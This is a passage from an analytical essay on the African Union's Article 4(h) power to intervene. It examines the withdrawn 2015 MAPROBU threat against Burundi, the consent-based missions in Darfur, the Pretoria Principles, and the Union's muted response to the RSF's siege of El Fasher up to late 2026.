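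The Union tried milder measures first. It sent envoys and refused to observe the July election, which Nkurunziza won. Its human-rights observers arrived late because Burundi demanded special visas for them. In October the PSC decided on travel bans and asset freezes against people fuelling the violence, but almost a year later the Commission had still not drawn up a list of names, according to the International Crisis Group's *The African Union and the Burundi Crisis* (2016). In May the PSC had also asked the Commission to plan for a force that could protect civilians. The planned force became the African Prevention and Protection Mission in Burundi, known by its French acronym, MAPROBU.

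### The attacks of 11 December and the ultimatum

Early on 11 December 2015, unidentified gunmen attacked three military posts in and around Bujumbura. Government forces pursued them into nearby neighbourhoods and killed many young men. At least 87 people died, by far the most in any incident since the crisis began. According to The EastAfrican's *AU peacekeepers will violate sovereignty, say Burundi MPs* (2015), the Burundian police put the dead at 79 attackers, four soldiers and four police officers, which would mean that no bystanders were killed. Human Rights Watch, in *Burundi: Government Investigations Ignore State Abuses*, found that police and soldiers had shot dead scores of people in the Nyakabiga and Musaga neighbourhoods, apparently in retaliation.

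A fact-finding team from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights was in Burundi that week. It reported arbitrary killings, targeted assassinations and torture. AU Commission officials in Addis Ababa had the Rwandan genocide in mind and wanted to show that they would not stand by.

The PSC's ambassadors met there on 17 December. Burundi was a member and the designated chair for the month, but the other members had its delegation leave during the substantive discussion, Paul Williams reported the next day in the Global Observatory's *Special Report* (2015). They then approved MAPROBU for a renewable six months, with up to 5,000 soldiers and police. The African Union's *Communiqué* (2015) gave Burundi 96 hours to confirm that it accepted the force. If it refused, the PSC would recommend that the Assembly implement Article 4(h).

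The PSC warned of "a real risk" of widespread violence and cited its power to anticipate policies that might lead to crimes against humanity, but it did not say that any of the three crimes in Article 4(h) was taking place. Solomon Dersso, a legal scholar who followed the negotiations closely, argues in *To Intervene or Not to Intervene?* (2016) that a credible fear of imminent crimes is enough under Article 4(h). That is a sensible reading of a clause written with Rwanda in mind, but it is not explicit in the text. The PSC also did not explain which crime it feared or on what evidence.

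When the PSC asked for Burundi's acceptance in the communiqué, it also cited a provision of its Protocol under which member states agree to accept and carry out its decisions. It was using Burundi's advance consent as a reason why Burundi ought to give ad hoc consent. The PSC would turn to Article 4(h), and the possibility of sending troops against the government's will, only if Burundi did not accept.

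### How the threat softened

Outside observers took the ultimatum seriously. On 18 December the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works to prevent wars, welcomed the PSC's "bold decision" in its *Statement on the AU Authorisation of a Peace Mission to Burundi* (2015).

The next day, with two days of the deadline left, Dlamini-Zuma wrote to the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, that planning for MAPROBU was "premised on the assumption" that Burundi would consent. She asked for UN money to deploy the mission on the basis of the government's "expressed consent". She enclosed the communiqué, but her letter mentioned neither Article 4(h) nor the 96 hours. The UN circulated the letter on 29 December as an annex to Ban's *Letter dated 24 December 2015 from the Secretary-General* (2015), so Burundi's diplomats could then read that the Commission was planning to deploy only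 with their government's consent.

The letter may reflect what the Commission had intended from the start, since the International Crisis Group's interviews suggest that officials conceived MAPROBU mainly as a threat to push Nkurunziza into talks. The interviews also suggest that some were convinced he would grudgingly accept the mission. Officials had no plan for a refusal, and by the weekend of 19 and 20 December his government had already called the mission an invasion force.

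On Monday 21 December, the day the ultimatum expired, both houses of parliament met in joint session for about five hours and unanimously rejected the force. The Speaker of the National Assembly, Pascal Nyabenda, said that Burundi was "at peace" apart from trouble in a few parts of the capital, as DW reported in *Burundian lawmakers oppose African peacekeepers* (2015). Members argued that the deployment would violate the constitution and the country's sovereignty. The National Security Council, which included the president and the whole cabinet, rejected the force the next day. According to VOA's *Burundi Rejects AU Force Deployment*, the foreign minister, Alain Nyamitwe, complained that the Union had not consulted his government. In a letter to Dlamini-Zuma on 23 December, he accused Rwanda of arming Burundian rebels and again called MAPROBU an invasion.

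Under the communiqué, Burundi's refusal should have led to a recommendation to the Assembly, but the Commission kept asking Burundi to agree. On 25 December it announced that Dlamini-Zuma had written to Nkurunziza urging him to consent, and on 29 December it offered to discuss the terms of the deployment. Nkurunziza replied the next day in a speech on state radio that if the troops came, "each Burundian must stand up to fight them" (DW's *Burundi president vows to fight AU peacekeepers* (2015)).

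By then Tanzania had publicly broken with the decision. It was a PSC member and also chaired the East African Community, the regional bloc in charge of mediation. Its foreign minister, Augustine Mahiga, said on 20 December that his country was "not in favour of deployment of foreign troops", according to a Tanzanian newspaper report, *Mahiga calls for talks to end Burundi bloodshed*. Two or three days later he said he hoped to persuade Dlamini-Zuma to reconsider. The Citizen's *Dar opposes AU force in Burundi* reports that he was about to visit Kampala and Bujumbura, partly to revive the peace talks and so avoid the deployment. Tanzania was sheltering more than 120,000 Burundian refugees and feared that foreign troops would make the fighting worse.

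Mahiga put his name to a statement supporting MAPROBU on 8 January, after meeting Dlamini-Zuma in Durban, but by the end of the month he was arguing against the force again. Nkurunziza's envoys toured the continent, telling other governments that the violence after the election had been fairly mild and was now under control. The Commission itself was moving towards a smaller force with a mandate adjusted to Burundi's objections. When its commissioner for peace and security, Smail Chergui, presented the plan of operations to the PSC on 21 January, he said it assumed Burundi's consent.

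### The summit of January 2016

The Union's leaders were due to meet in Addis Ababa at the end of January. On 28 January their ministers elected a new PSC, and Burundi won another two-year term with 38 votes. The Union then had 54 members, so this was two more votes than the Assembly would have needed to authorise an intervention against Burundi. Dersso reads the result, with some caution, as a sign that many governments doubted how grave the situation was. It is weak evidence, because Burundi and Chad were the only candidates for Central Africa's two vacant seats, and Burundi received fewer votes than any other successful candidate. Even so, governments could have withheld their votes if they believed Burundi was committing crimes against humanity, and most did not.

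The PSC met on 29 January at the level of heads of state, although most sent ministers or ambassadors. The Burundian delegation made its statement and left. Dersso's notes are the fullest record of what followed in the closed session.

Dlamini-Zuma opened by explaining the purpose of the force and said there would be "absolutely no reason" to deploy it if Burundi became stable. Chergui argued for sending it gradually and with Burundi's consent. His written report proposed that the PSC appeal again for that consent and express its determination to take "the necessary action" if Burundi did not give it. Even the force's main supporters were therefore no longer openly asking to intervene against the government's will.

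Mahiga argued that dialogue could still resolve the crisis. He said that the violence had fallen since December, that fewer refugees were leaving, and that the "drama" of a deployment would wreck the talks and cause panic. He did not rule out sending troops later if a peace agreement called for them, but said Burundi would have to consent.

President Yahya Jammeh of The Gambia rejected the idea. He said the matter was internal unless Burundi's elected government issued an invitation, and that his country would fight a forced deployment "tooth and nail". President Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea, who was chairing, thought that foreign troops could make things worse and that sending them now was premature. He said the Union could return to the idea if talks failed and the situation deteriorated. Uganda's vice-president, whose country was leading the mediation, spoke only about the peace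 process.

Most members said nothing. The Commission had nevertheless prepared a draft in which the PSC would recommend that the Assembly implement Article 4(h). Chad, South Africa and others asked for the references to military intervention to be removed. The Commission and the members discussed the text for another week, and the final version appeared on 6 February as the African Union's *Communique* (2016). The PSC had decided "not to deploy MAPROBU because it considers it premature", and would instead send a high-level delegation to discuss dialogue.

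The PSC therefore never made the recommendation it had promised in December, and the Assembly had nothing to vote on. The Assembly still discussed Burundi in closed session on 30 and 31 January, this time with the Burundian delegation in the room. Chergui again presented the force as something Burundi might accept. Burundi replied that "no armed force is expected in Bujumbura". Obiang doubted the need for intervention without clear evidence of genocide or civil war. Chad's president, Idriss Déby, who had just become chairman of the Assembly, was blunter with Burundi than most. He said, "You are a sovereign country, but you cannot tell us that everything is ok," though he added that the Union could not force Burundi to accept MAPROBU.

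Déby was wrong on the plain text of Article 4(h), which Burundi had ratified. Dersso does not record anyone saying so. Ibrahima Fall, the Commission's special representative for the region, told the press during the summit that the Union had never meant to intervene by force and called the idea "unimaginable".

The Commission made one more attempt on 4 February, when it announced that the delegation of four presidents and Ethiopia's prime minister would also discuss MAPROBU "if accepted by the Government of Burundi". Discussing the force went beyond what the PSC had agreed. Nyamitwe had already said that if the leaders were coming to persuade Nkurunziza to take the force, the delegation had "failed already". Their visit on 25 and 26 February resulted in two contradictory statements, one from South Africa's president, Jacob Zuma, and one from the Commission.

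### Troops, money and a UN mandate

Even a united PSC would have found its threat hard to carry out. The troops were to come from the Eastern Africa Standby Force, the regional part of the Union's standby system. The force had declared itself ready a year earlier, but its ten member states had only pledged units that they would still have to assemble. Burundi, Ethiopia, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda had each pledged one battalion, and these five made up most of the promised infantry.

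The standby force could not use Burundi's own battalion. It could not use Rwanda's either, because Burundi accused Rwanda of backing Burundian rebels, and on 22 December President Paul Kagame ruled out taking part (The EastAfrican's *Rwanda will not contribute troops to AU mission in Burundi, Kagame says* (2015)). Kenya and Uganda already had more than 10,000 soldiers between them in the Union's mission in Somalia. A Western diplomat told the International Crisis Group that the force would need at least six months to prepare to deploy to Burundi. On 30 January the heads of state of its member countries agreed to deploy it as part of MAPROBU, but only "subject to consent by the Republic of Burundi".

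The plan of operations did not consider a forced entry. *In hindsight* (2016), an analysis by the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation, notes that MAPROBU was a preventive mission, which the Union's planners class separately from operations to stop genocide and crimes against humanity. A force of 5,000, including police, might have been able to patrol parts of Bujumbura with the government's cooperation, but without it the force would have been at war with the much larger Burundian army and police.

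The Union could not pay for the mission either. In December the PSC asked the UN to fund the mission's logistics from UN members' compulsory contributions. The Union's budget for 2016 was $417 million, not including peace operations, and its members were due to provide about $170 million of that. At the end of 2015 they had paid only 68 per cent of what they owed.

The PSC had also asked the Security Council for a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers measures that do not need a government's consent. The Council replied on 19 December with a press statement that it "took note with interest" of the communiqué. The Commission had not warned the Council's members in advance, hoping that they would follow Africa's lead. But the African members had no common position. Angola had supported Nkurunziza's third term, and Egypt, which joined in January, insisted on the host's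 consent. In the Global Observatory's *Special Report, Part 2* (2016), Williams judged that the Council was unlikely to repeat its 2011 authorisation for Libya, particularly with ground troops, because many states believed that NATO had exceeded its mandate there.

The most serious weakness was probably that no government was committed to the deployment. Nigeria, Ethiopia and Algeria had strongly supported the December communiqué, and Uganda less strongly, but none of them argued for a forced deployment at the January summit. The Commission drafts most PSC decisions, often with little input from the members, who then have 24 hours to object. An official told the International Crisis Group that only about a third of the members sent this draft to their capitals in that time. Some governments learned only afterwards what their ambassadors had agreed to.

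### Burundi's soldiers in Somalia

The Union also relied on Burundi for about 5,000 soldiers in its mission in Somalia, roughly as many as it proposed to send to Burundi. Government ministers used this to argue at home that a country that sent peacekeepers abroad did not need any itself. The ruling party organised weekend demonstrations in support of the army.

Burundi's government also depended, in principle, on the deployment in Somalia. The European Union paid each Burundian soldier there about $828 a month, of which the government kept $200, or about a million dollars a month for 5,000 soldiers. Williams describes the deployment as arguably the African Union's most important source of leverage over Nkurunziza. The PSC asked for checks on Burundian soldiers serving in its missions but never threatened to send the contingent home.

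It had reasons for caution. Thousands of armed men would have returned to a country in crisis after losing most of their income, and the army might have split along ethnic lines. The mission in Somalia would also have had to replace them. Some of Nkurunziza's opponents nevertheless ran a social-media campaign that first called for the soldiers to come home and protect civilians, and later questioned whether members of an army accused of crimes in Burundi should serve as peacekeepers.

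An intervention would have made these problems much worse, because the Union would have been fighting Burundian soldiers in Bujumbura while relying on their colleagues in Mogadishu. By supplying those troops, a small, poor country had made itself hard to coerce, and it would have been just as well protected if it had been committing far worse crimes.

### Why the member states backed away

Wilén and Williams give two main reasons for the outcome. Burundi's diplomacy was skilful, including its use of the peacekeepers, and several authoritarian leaders did not want to set a precedent for putting the protection of civilians above sovereignty. The mediator, Yoweri Museveni of Uganda, had been in power for thirty years and had removed his country's term limits. Kagame was changing Rwanda's constitution so he could stay until 2034, and in the Democratic Republic of Congo Joseph Kabila was delaying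 elections. Leaders in this position had little interest in punishing Nkurunziza for the third term that had started the crisis.

Dersso thinks this is too simple. In his account, member states seriously doubted that Burundi had reached the threshold for intervention, particularly once the violence had eased, and the Commission gave them no strong evidence that it had. They also believed that mediation had hardly been tried. Procedure further weakened support for the December decision. Nobody formally presented it to the January summit, which started again from the beginning. Foreign ministries had taken over from the ambassadors in Addis Ababa and were not committed to what the ambassadors had approved. One unnamed PSC ambassador reportedly said that the information behind the December decision had "exaggerated the threat of civil war and genocide".

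The speeches alone cannot settle the disagreement. A president who feared a precedent would be unlikely to say so, and could use the word "premature" instead. The silence of most members fits both accounts. But the International Crisis Group, drawing on interviews with diplomats and officials, reports that governments with poor human-rights records feared Article 4(h) might one day be applied to them. *In hindsight* adds that many heads of state associated the deployment with regime change.

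The AU's handling of the milder options also supports Wilén and Williams, because it suggests a broader reluctance to put pressure on a sitting president. Member states never imposed the sanctions they had agreed in October, and the PSC limited its delegation to talking about dialogue. If the threshold for using force had been the only obstacle, member states could have imposed those sanctions or pressed Burundi to accept a smaller mission.

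Still, Dersso is right that the case for sending troops was weak by the end of January. Williams himself wrote in February that conditions probably did not warrant forcible intervention on either moral or prudential grounds. Supporters of the force could not show how 5,000 unwelcome soldiers would make Burundians safer. Fear of setting a precedent may explain why so few governments wanted to help the Commission, but governments without that fear might have reached the same decision.

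### What the UN later found

Obiang demanded clear evidence of genocide or civil war, but crimes against humanity are enough under Article 4(h). A government can commit such crimes without a war or an intention to destroy an ethnic group. The clause does not require the Union to exhaust mediation first, although Dersso finds that principle in the wider debate on humanitarian intervention.

Later investigations suggest that the situation in Burundi had met the treaty's threshold for intervention. In 2016 three independent experts working for the UN Human Rights Council wrote that they could not exclude that some violations amounted to crimes against humanity (United Nations (2016)). They had conducted 227 interviews. They also warned that, given the country's history, the danger of genocide "looms large". By then the UN human rights office had verified 564 executions, according to *Risk of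 crimes against humanity in Burundi*, a news report on the experts' findings.

A UN Commission of Inquiry went further in September 2017, finding reasonable grounds to believe that crimes against humanity had been taking place since April 2015 and asking the International Criminal Court to investigate (United Nations' *Burundi* (2017)). It held officials "at the highest level" mainly responsible, along with senior members of the intelligence service, police, army and ruling party's youth league (Africanews' *Burundi state officials are liable for crimes against humanity* (2017)). The armed opposition had also committed abuses, but the commission found these difficult to document.

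"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court needs to convict. The finding also came 21 months after the ultimatum. In January 2016 the governments had the preliminary results of one short mission, some observers' reports and Burundi's assurances.

### Whether the threat did any good

The PSC wanted to reduce the violence and bring the government and opposition into talks. Dersso and Williams think the threat may have helped with both aims, although neither claims to have proved it.

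Killing on the scale of 11 December did not recur. Dersso cites falling numbers of deaths and refugees in the following weeks, and Williams reports between 15 and 22 deaths a week from late December. But comparing those weeks with December makes the threat look more effective than it was. Wilén and Williams cite a count of 668 deaths between late April and 19 December, or about 20 a week, so the killing had returned to roughly its earlier rate. The same monitoring project later counted 1,155 deaths for the year to April 2016, which does not suggest a lasting fall either, though some of the increase may come from earlier deaths recorded late.

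The form of the violence may have changed more than its amount. By September 2016 the International Crisis Group described a low-intensity war of targeted assassinations, disappearances and torture. It thought the government had learned that keeping casualties down limited outside scrutiny. If so, international attention may have prevented another massacre without ending the repression. The threat drew some of that attention, but the deaths of 87 people would have drawn much of it anyway.

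The evidence that the threat affected the talks is somewhat better. The government and opposition met under Museveni's mediation at Entebbe in Uganda on 28 December, eleven days after the ultimatum. They might have met without the threat, because Uganda had been preparing the talks since at least November and the PSC had called their launch "imminent" in the same communiqué that contained the threat. But the mediation had been stuck for months, and Tanzania hurried to restart it partly to keep the force out, so the threat probably did speed up the meeting.

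The progress did not last. The parties argued over who should take part and when to meet again, while Museveni was busy with his own re-election. Talks under a new facilitator, the former Tanzanian president Benjamin Mkapa, collapsed in July 2016. Later that month the Security Council approved up to 228 police officers to monitor the situation in Burundi. Nkurunziza's government had already resisted a threat to send 5,000 troops, which was withdrawn after six weeks, and it rejected the police within days.

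## Sudan: Darfur from 2003 and the war since 2023

In January 2016 some leaders opposed sending troops to Burundi because they had seen no clear evidence of genocide or civil war. Darfur, in western Sudan, was plainly in a civil war, and the Union's own investigators had told it of atrocities there as early as 2004.

The war in Darfur began in 2003, when rebels drawn mostly from non-Arab communities took up arms against the government in Khartoum. The government fought back with its army, its aircraft and Arab militias known as the Janjaweed, who attacked villages as well as rebels. In April 2008 John Holmes, then the UN's humanitarian chief, estimated that 300,000 people might have died, including deaths from hunger and disease. By comparison, the death count for the first year of Burundi's crisis was little more than a thousand.

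*Stopping mass atrocities in Africa and the Pretoria Principles* (Perez-Leon-Acevedo, 2016) describes what investigators found in Darfur. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights visited in July 2004, blamed mass atrocities mainly on the state and its allies, and recommended that Sudan accept an international inquiry. In January 2005, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that the government and the Janjaweed were responsible for war crimes and crimes against humanity. It found no state policy of genocide, but said that some individuals might have acted with genocidal intent and that a court should decide whether they had. It also found that the rebels had committed war crimes, though not in a systematic pattern. The Security Council then referred Darfur to the International Criminal Court, whose judges later issued arrest warrants for President Omar al-Bashir on charges covering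 all three crimes in Article 4(h).

The Union rejected the word genocide but accepted that war crimes and crimes against humanity had taken place. Either is enough under Article 4(h), so the argument about genocide took up time without affecting whether the Union could intervene. Kuwali (2008), in *The conundrum of conditions for intervention under article 4(h)*, names Rwanda and Darfur as crises in which governments spent valuable time "debating labels". Kuwali also considers the clause incomplete, because it lists crimes without saying how grave the situation must be before the Union acts. The criticism is fair, since a single soldier who murders a prisoner commits a war crime, but a threshold high enough to exclude Darfur would also exclude nearly every other case.

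### A mission with Khartoum's permission

The PSC began work in May 2004, with Darfur already on its agenda. Its founders had promised that Africa would be the first to condemn grave abuses and the first to respond. Said Djinnit, then the Union's commissioner for peace and security, and El-Ghassim Wane, who worked on conflicts at the Commission, recall that promise in ACCORD's *Africa and the Sudan Tragedy*. The Commission and Chad had secured a humanitarian ceasefire in April. The Commission negotiated the rules for monitoring it in late May and sent military observers immediately afterwards, a quick response for a Union less than two years old. The African Union Mission in Sudan (AMIS) eventually grew to about 8,000 people.

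The mission rested on ad hoc consent. Perez-Leon-Acevedo places it under Article 4(j), the provision for governments that ask for help, and says it resulted from an agreement between the PSC and the parties to the conflict. In October 2004 the PSC allowed the mission to protect civilians it found under imminent threat in its immediate vicinity, if it had the means. The same decision left the general protection of civilians to the Sudanese government, whose army and militias were doing most of the killing.

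Darfur is about the size of Spain, so 8,000 people could watch only a small part of it. They had no mandate to disarm the Janjaweed or to stop the government from bombing villages. Djinnit and Wane write that the government and the armed groups obstructed the mission, which was also constantly short of money. They still believe it relieved suffering and kept a political process possible. The peace agreement the Union helped broker at Abuja in 2006 failed almost at once.

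The AU had practical reasons for asking Khartoum's permission. The PSC was new, the African Standby Force did not exist, and Sudan had a large army that had said it did not want an intervention. Sudan also had a seat on the PSC. According to Perez-Leon-Acevedo, it used that seat to block discussion of Darfur, although the Protocol required it to withdraw from a matter to which it was a party.

As the violence increased, the UN wanted to take over by extending its existing mission in Sudan. The Security Council authorised this in August 2006, but the resolution invited Sudan's consent and Sudan refused. The compromise, in July 2007, was the African Union–United Nations Hybrid Operation in Darfur (UNAMID), a joint force of up to about 26,000 soldiers and police. It too was a peacekeeping force that needed the government's cooperation, and Khartoum often denied it access to areas where there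 was fighting. The mission closed at the end of 2020.

Perez-Leon-Acevedo rightly calls the UN's conduct contradictory, because the Security Council was acting under Chapter VII of the Charter and yet sought the agreement of a government involved in the atrocities. The Council did this even though nobody disputes its legal power to send troops without the host's consent. Doubts about whether Article 4(h) is lawful can therefore explain only a small part of the Union's choice in Darfur. Governments did not want to fight the Sudanese army, and they would not have wanted to even if every lawyer had accepted Article 4(h).

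### The Pretoria Principles

In December 2012 the University of Pretoria held a conference of scholars and other experts on how the Union should use Article 4(h). They drafted and adopted guidelines called the Pretoria Principles on Ending Mass Atrocities. The Principles are not binding, but Perez-Leon-Acevedo suggests that they may count as "soft law", a loose term for texts that influence states without obliging them. He concedes that a critic could see them as only the views of a handful of scholars.

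The Principles fill several of the gaps in the treaty. They would allow the Union to intervene when people are at risk of the three crimes, before the crimes happen. Under the Principles, the Assembly should put saving lives ahead of an "overly legalistic ascertainment" of which crime has occurred, which is probably a response to the argument over genocide in Darfur. They also require that the government be unwilling or unable to protect its own population, a condition that Article 4(h) lacks. They treat military force as a last resort and call for the word "right" to be read as a duty as far as feasible.

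The Principles say that the Union legally requires the Security Council's authorisation. They add that where the Council is unwilling or indecisive, the members' grant of a right to intervene gives the Union "greater space" to act. They do not say how much. The phrase could mean that the Union may go ahead alone, as Amvane argues for cases of deadlock, or only that it has a stronger case to put to the Council.

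Perez-Leon-Acevedo's article turns this into a test of five conditions, which the Union must satisfy in order, and applies it to Darfur as of 2016 and to Libya. The existence of the crimes is the easiest condition to satisfy. Besides the findings of 2004 and 2005, the article cites later UN reports and a June 2016 report in which the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court described continuing air attacks on civilians.

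Sudan also fails the test of willingness and ability. The UN inquiry had called Sudan's measures against the crimes "grossly inadequate and ineffective", and in 2013 the UN and the Union jointly attributed the continuing impunity to a lack of political will or capacity. Khartoum stopped cooperating with the International Criminal Court in 2007, when the court issued its first warrants against state officials. The Union had little standing to object, because in 2009 its Assembly had told members not to help arrest Bashir.

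Military force must then be the only measure left. By 2016 the Union and the UN had tried two peacekeeping missions, travel bans, asset freezes, an arms embargo and criminal prosecution, and civilians were still dying. The condition was clearly met by then, but the war had begun thirteen years earlier. Perez-Leon-Acevedo requires the Union to exhaust every non-military measure before it uses force, which it could not have done by the summer of 2004, when the first observers had only just arrived and the violence was near its worst. A test this strict would seldom permit intervention in time to stop a massacre.

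The Assembly then decides in two stages. It first establishes whether the crimes are taking place or are very likely, and then weighs everything else, including its military capacity, the position of the Security Council and the lives that an intervention might cost. For Darfur, the first stage was complete. Perez-Leon-Acevedo admits that there were real obstacles at the second, including Sudan's resistance, the absence of the standby force and uncertainty about the Council, but concludes that after so many years of killing the Assembly should have authorised an intervention.

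The last condition is that the Union seeks the Security Council's authorisation. Perez-Leon-Acevedo acknowledges that China and Russia had interests in Sudan's oil and had avoided confronting its government, but argues that permanent members have a special responsibility not to veto measures against mass atrocities, so the Council ought to have agreed.

The article concludes that Darfur met all five conditions. The evidence is strong for the crimes, the government's unwillingness and the failure of other measures. For the other two conditions, the article shows only what the Assembly and the Council should have decided, and neither had made such a decision. The test also gives little weight to whether an intervention would work. Perez-Leon-Acevedo writes that the Union would have needed outside help to overcome Sudan's "well-organised and strong" forces, but does not say who would have given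 it. The article makes a good legal and moral case that the Union would have been entitled to act with the Council's approval, but it does not show that going to war with Sudan would have made the people of Darfur safer.

### El Fasher

In 2013 Bashir's government reorganised many of the Janjaweed into a paramilitary organisation, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). Bashir lost power in April 2019 after a popular uprising. The army and the RSF shared power with civilians until October 2021, when the army commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, removed the civilian prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok. The Union suspended Sudan from its activities that month. In April 2023 the army and the RSF went to war with each other.

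Djinnit and Wane estimate that the war has killed 150,000 people since 2023, while the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2026) puts the toll in the tens of thousands. Both estimate that at least 13 million people have been driven from their homes.

By November 2023 the RSF held every state capital in Darfur except El Fasher, in North Darfur. Amnesty International interviewed 247 people and examined satellite images and 89 videos to investigate what happened there. It published its findings on 1 July 2026, and allAfrica's *RSF Atrocities in El Fasher 'A Stain on the Conscience of Humanity'* (2026) reproduces its summary. From early 2024 RSF fighters attacked the villages and displacement camps around the city, many of them home to the Zaghawa, a non-Arab people, and went on burning houses long after the residents had fled. From May 2024 they besieged the city, shelling it almost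 daily and restricting food until people ate peanut-oil residue normally fed to animals. They launched their final assault on 26 October 2025. Civilians who tried to escape faced 57 kilometres of earth banks.

Amnesty concluded that the RSF had committed crimes against humanity, including murder, extermination, rape, enslavement and persecution, and had ethnically cleansed the Zaghawa from areas near El Fasher. It is still investigating whether the acts amount to genocide. UN investigators had reached similar conclusions earlier. The Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission for Sudan reported in September 2025, during the siege, that the RSF was committing crimes against humanity in the city. In February 2026 the UN human rights office put the number of killings in the first three days of the final assault at more than 6,000, and the fact-finding mission wrote that the RSF's conduct bore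 the hallmarks of genocide.

A mission of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the Union's own human-rights body, reported in 2025 that the army, the RSF and their allies had all committed widespread abuses. Djinnit and Wane regard its report as conclusive proof of at least war crimes and crimes against humanity. So before El Fasher fell, the Union had the kind of evidence that several presidents had found lacking in Burundi.

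### A protection plan without a date

On 21 May 2024, in the first weeks of the siege, the PSC asked the African Commission to investigate reported atrocities in El Fasher. A month later it repeated the request and proposed an extraordinary summit on Sudan, as Amnesty International's *All eyes on proposed AU probe in Sudan* (2024) records. In October 2024 the PSC told the RSF to lift the siege immediately (Radio Dabanga's *AU urges dialogue, 'rejects military solutions' in Sudan* (2024)). It repeated the demand in August 2025, and the RSF ignored it both times.

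Mediation was no more successful. The Commission set up a high-level panel in January 2024, and the PSC later added a committee of presidents under Uganda's Yoweri Museveni, who had also mediated in Burundi. Chatham House's *The AU summit is an opportunity for decisive action* (2026) argues that the panel never had enough political influence and that the two bodies hindered each other. Many Sudanese civilians thought that Uganda favoured the RSF and that Egypt, another influential member of the PSC, favoured the army.

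The PSC held an emergency meeting on 28 October 2025, two days after the final assault began. In its communiqué, the PSC condemned the RSF's "criminal activities against Sudanese civilians" and set three tasks, each due within three weeks. The Commission was to draw up a plan for protecting civilians, the African Union's envoy on genocide prevention, Adama Dieng, was to lead a fact-finding mission, and a sanctions committee was to identify the foreign backers of the war. The PSC also reaffirmed its respect for Sudan's sovereignty and did not mention Article 4(h).

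On 16 December, seven weeks later, the PSC asked for the protection plan again, but the African Union's communiqué no longer set a deadline. When the PSC's ministers met on 12 February 2026, they did not ask for a plan, according to the African Union's communiqué, but gave the sanctions committee another three months to name the foreign backers. The PSC had first adopted a similar decision in June 2024, and almost two years later Amani Africa's *Briefing on the situation in Sudan* found no progress on it. On 8 April 2026 the PSC held a session on preventing genocide, but according to Amani Africa's *April Monthly Digest 2026* (2026), it did not refer to Sudan.

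Within four months, the PSC's decisions on Sudan no longer included the plan for protecting civilians. The PSC did not have to withdraw a threat, as it did over Burundi, because it had never made one over Sudan.

### Who asked for an intervention

Requests for a protection force began well before El Fasher fell. In June 2024, Human Rights Watch asked the Union to work with the UN on a mission to protect civilians, particularly in El Fasher (*AU* (2024)). In September 2024, the UN fact-finding mission called for an independent and impartial force. The African Commission's mission also recommended a force to protect civilians, as well as an international judicial mechanism and a wider arms embargo (Pan-African News' *Sudan Warns African Union Mission Against Finalizing Report Without Wider Testimony* (2026)). In July 2026, Amnesty repeated the call for a force.

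Fewer people have called for Article 4(h) by name. Djinnit and Wane did so in January 2026, in careful terms. They want the PSC to consider "formally determining" whether the situation has reached the threshold, but acknowledge that the Union has no capacity to send a force that could stop the atrocities. They think a finding would still have political value because it would make the gravity of the crisis clear and strengthen the Union's diplomacy. They also propose remote monitoring of violations, consultations on a protection mission with the UN, and temporary powers for the African Court in Arusha to try atrocity crimes.

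Chatham House went further on 13 February, the day before the Union's annual summit. It urged the heads of state to invoke Article 4(h) themselves, which would acknowledge that the crimes had taken place and "raise the political cost" for the warring parties and their sponsors. The heads of state did not invoke it at the summit. No organ of the Union has publicly answered either proposal or explained why the clause does not apply.

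Both proposals would use Article 4(h) to make a declaration, without sending troops. A formal finding would cost the Union little, put the governments that arm the RSF in a more awkward position, and create a record for later trials. But it would probably have little effect on the RSF. Burundi's government had a seat in the Union and a reputation among its neighbours to protect, and it still defied a threat of 5,000 troops. The RSF has no seat to lose, and its commanders would know from the start that no force was coming. Publicly using the Union's strongest legal power without result might also make the next government less afraid of it.

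### The visit to Khartoum and the dispute over dialogue

The Union moved closer to the army's side while it let the protection plan lapse. At a February 2026 meeting chaired by Egypt's foreign minister, the PSC refused to lift Sudan's suspension (Radio Dabanga's *African Peace and Security Council declines to lift Sudan's AU suspension* (2026)). Yet in the communiqué it called the army-led administration the "Transitional Government", welcomed its return to Khartoum and encouraged it to carry out its peace initiative. Both Chatham House and the RSF's political alliance saw this as a move to legitimise one side of the war. The alliance had set up a rival government, which the PSC rejects.

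A PSC delegation led by Algeria's ambassador visited Khartoum on 16 and 17 August 2026 and met Burhan. Sudan's foreign minister called the visit historic, but Sudan Tribune's *AU visit to Sudan did not discuss lifting suspension, sources say* (2026) cites Union officials who said the delegation told Burhan that his administration originated in an unconstitutional takeover, and that the Union would lift the suspension only after concrete steps towards democratic rule. The Sudanese side offered a plan for a ceasefire, a national dialogue and elections. Its main condition was that the RSF end its rebellion and withdraw from civilian buildings. The delegation agreed to pass the plan to the Assembly without commenting on it.

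The Commission was less reserved. Its chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, had already widened the guest list for a Sudanese dialogue without the agreement of the other mediators, according to Africa Intelligence's *The African Union's unilateral move has shaken the Quintet* (2026). The Quintet consists of the African Union, the UN, the European Union, the Arab League and the East African bloc IGAD. On 31 August the Commission publicly welcomed a dialogue initiative that Burhan had proposed.

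Two days later, Sudanese political and civil groups opposed to the war sent the PSC a protest, described in Radio Dabanga's *Sudanese anti-war forces reject AU backing for El Burhan dialogue* (2026). They did not object to dialogue, but warned that talks in territory held by one side, without a ceasefire, could legitimise military rule and deepen the country's division. They also accused the Commission of contradicting the PSC, which wanted a truce and a ceasefire before any political process.

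The PSC's February communiqué supports them on that last point. In it, the PSC called for a humanitarian truce leading to a ceasefire, "in order to pave the way" for a dialogue. The Commission could answer that the communiqué also praised the army-led government's peace initiative. The PSC had encouraged both positions, and the Commission chose the one that suited Burhan.

The Quintet announced a visit to Khartoum for 8 to 10 September. In early October Burhan raised Sudan's suspension with the president of Burundi, who chaired the Union that year. allAfrica's *Foreign Minister* (2026) reports that Sudan was then expecting Youssouf in Khartoum to discuss its membership. Late in 2026 the Union was thus negotiating over Sudan's return to its meetings, but it had sent no protection force and had not invoked Article 4(h).

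### Whose consent was missing

The heads of state had written Article 4(h) for cases like Darfur in 2004, where a government was killing its own people. In El Fasher, the accused force was fighting the government, and Sudan's army helped defend the city.

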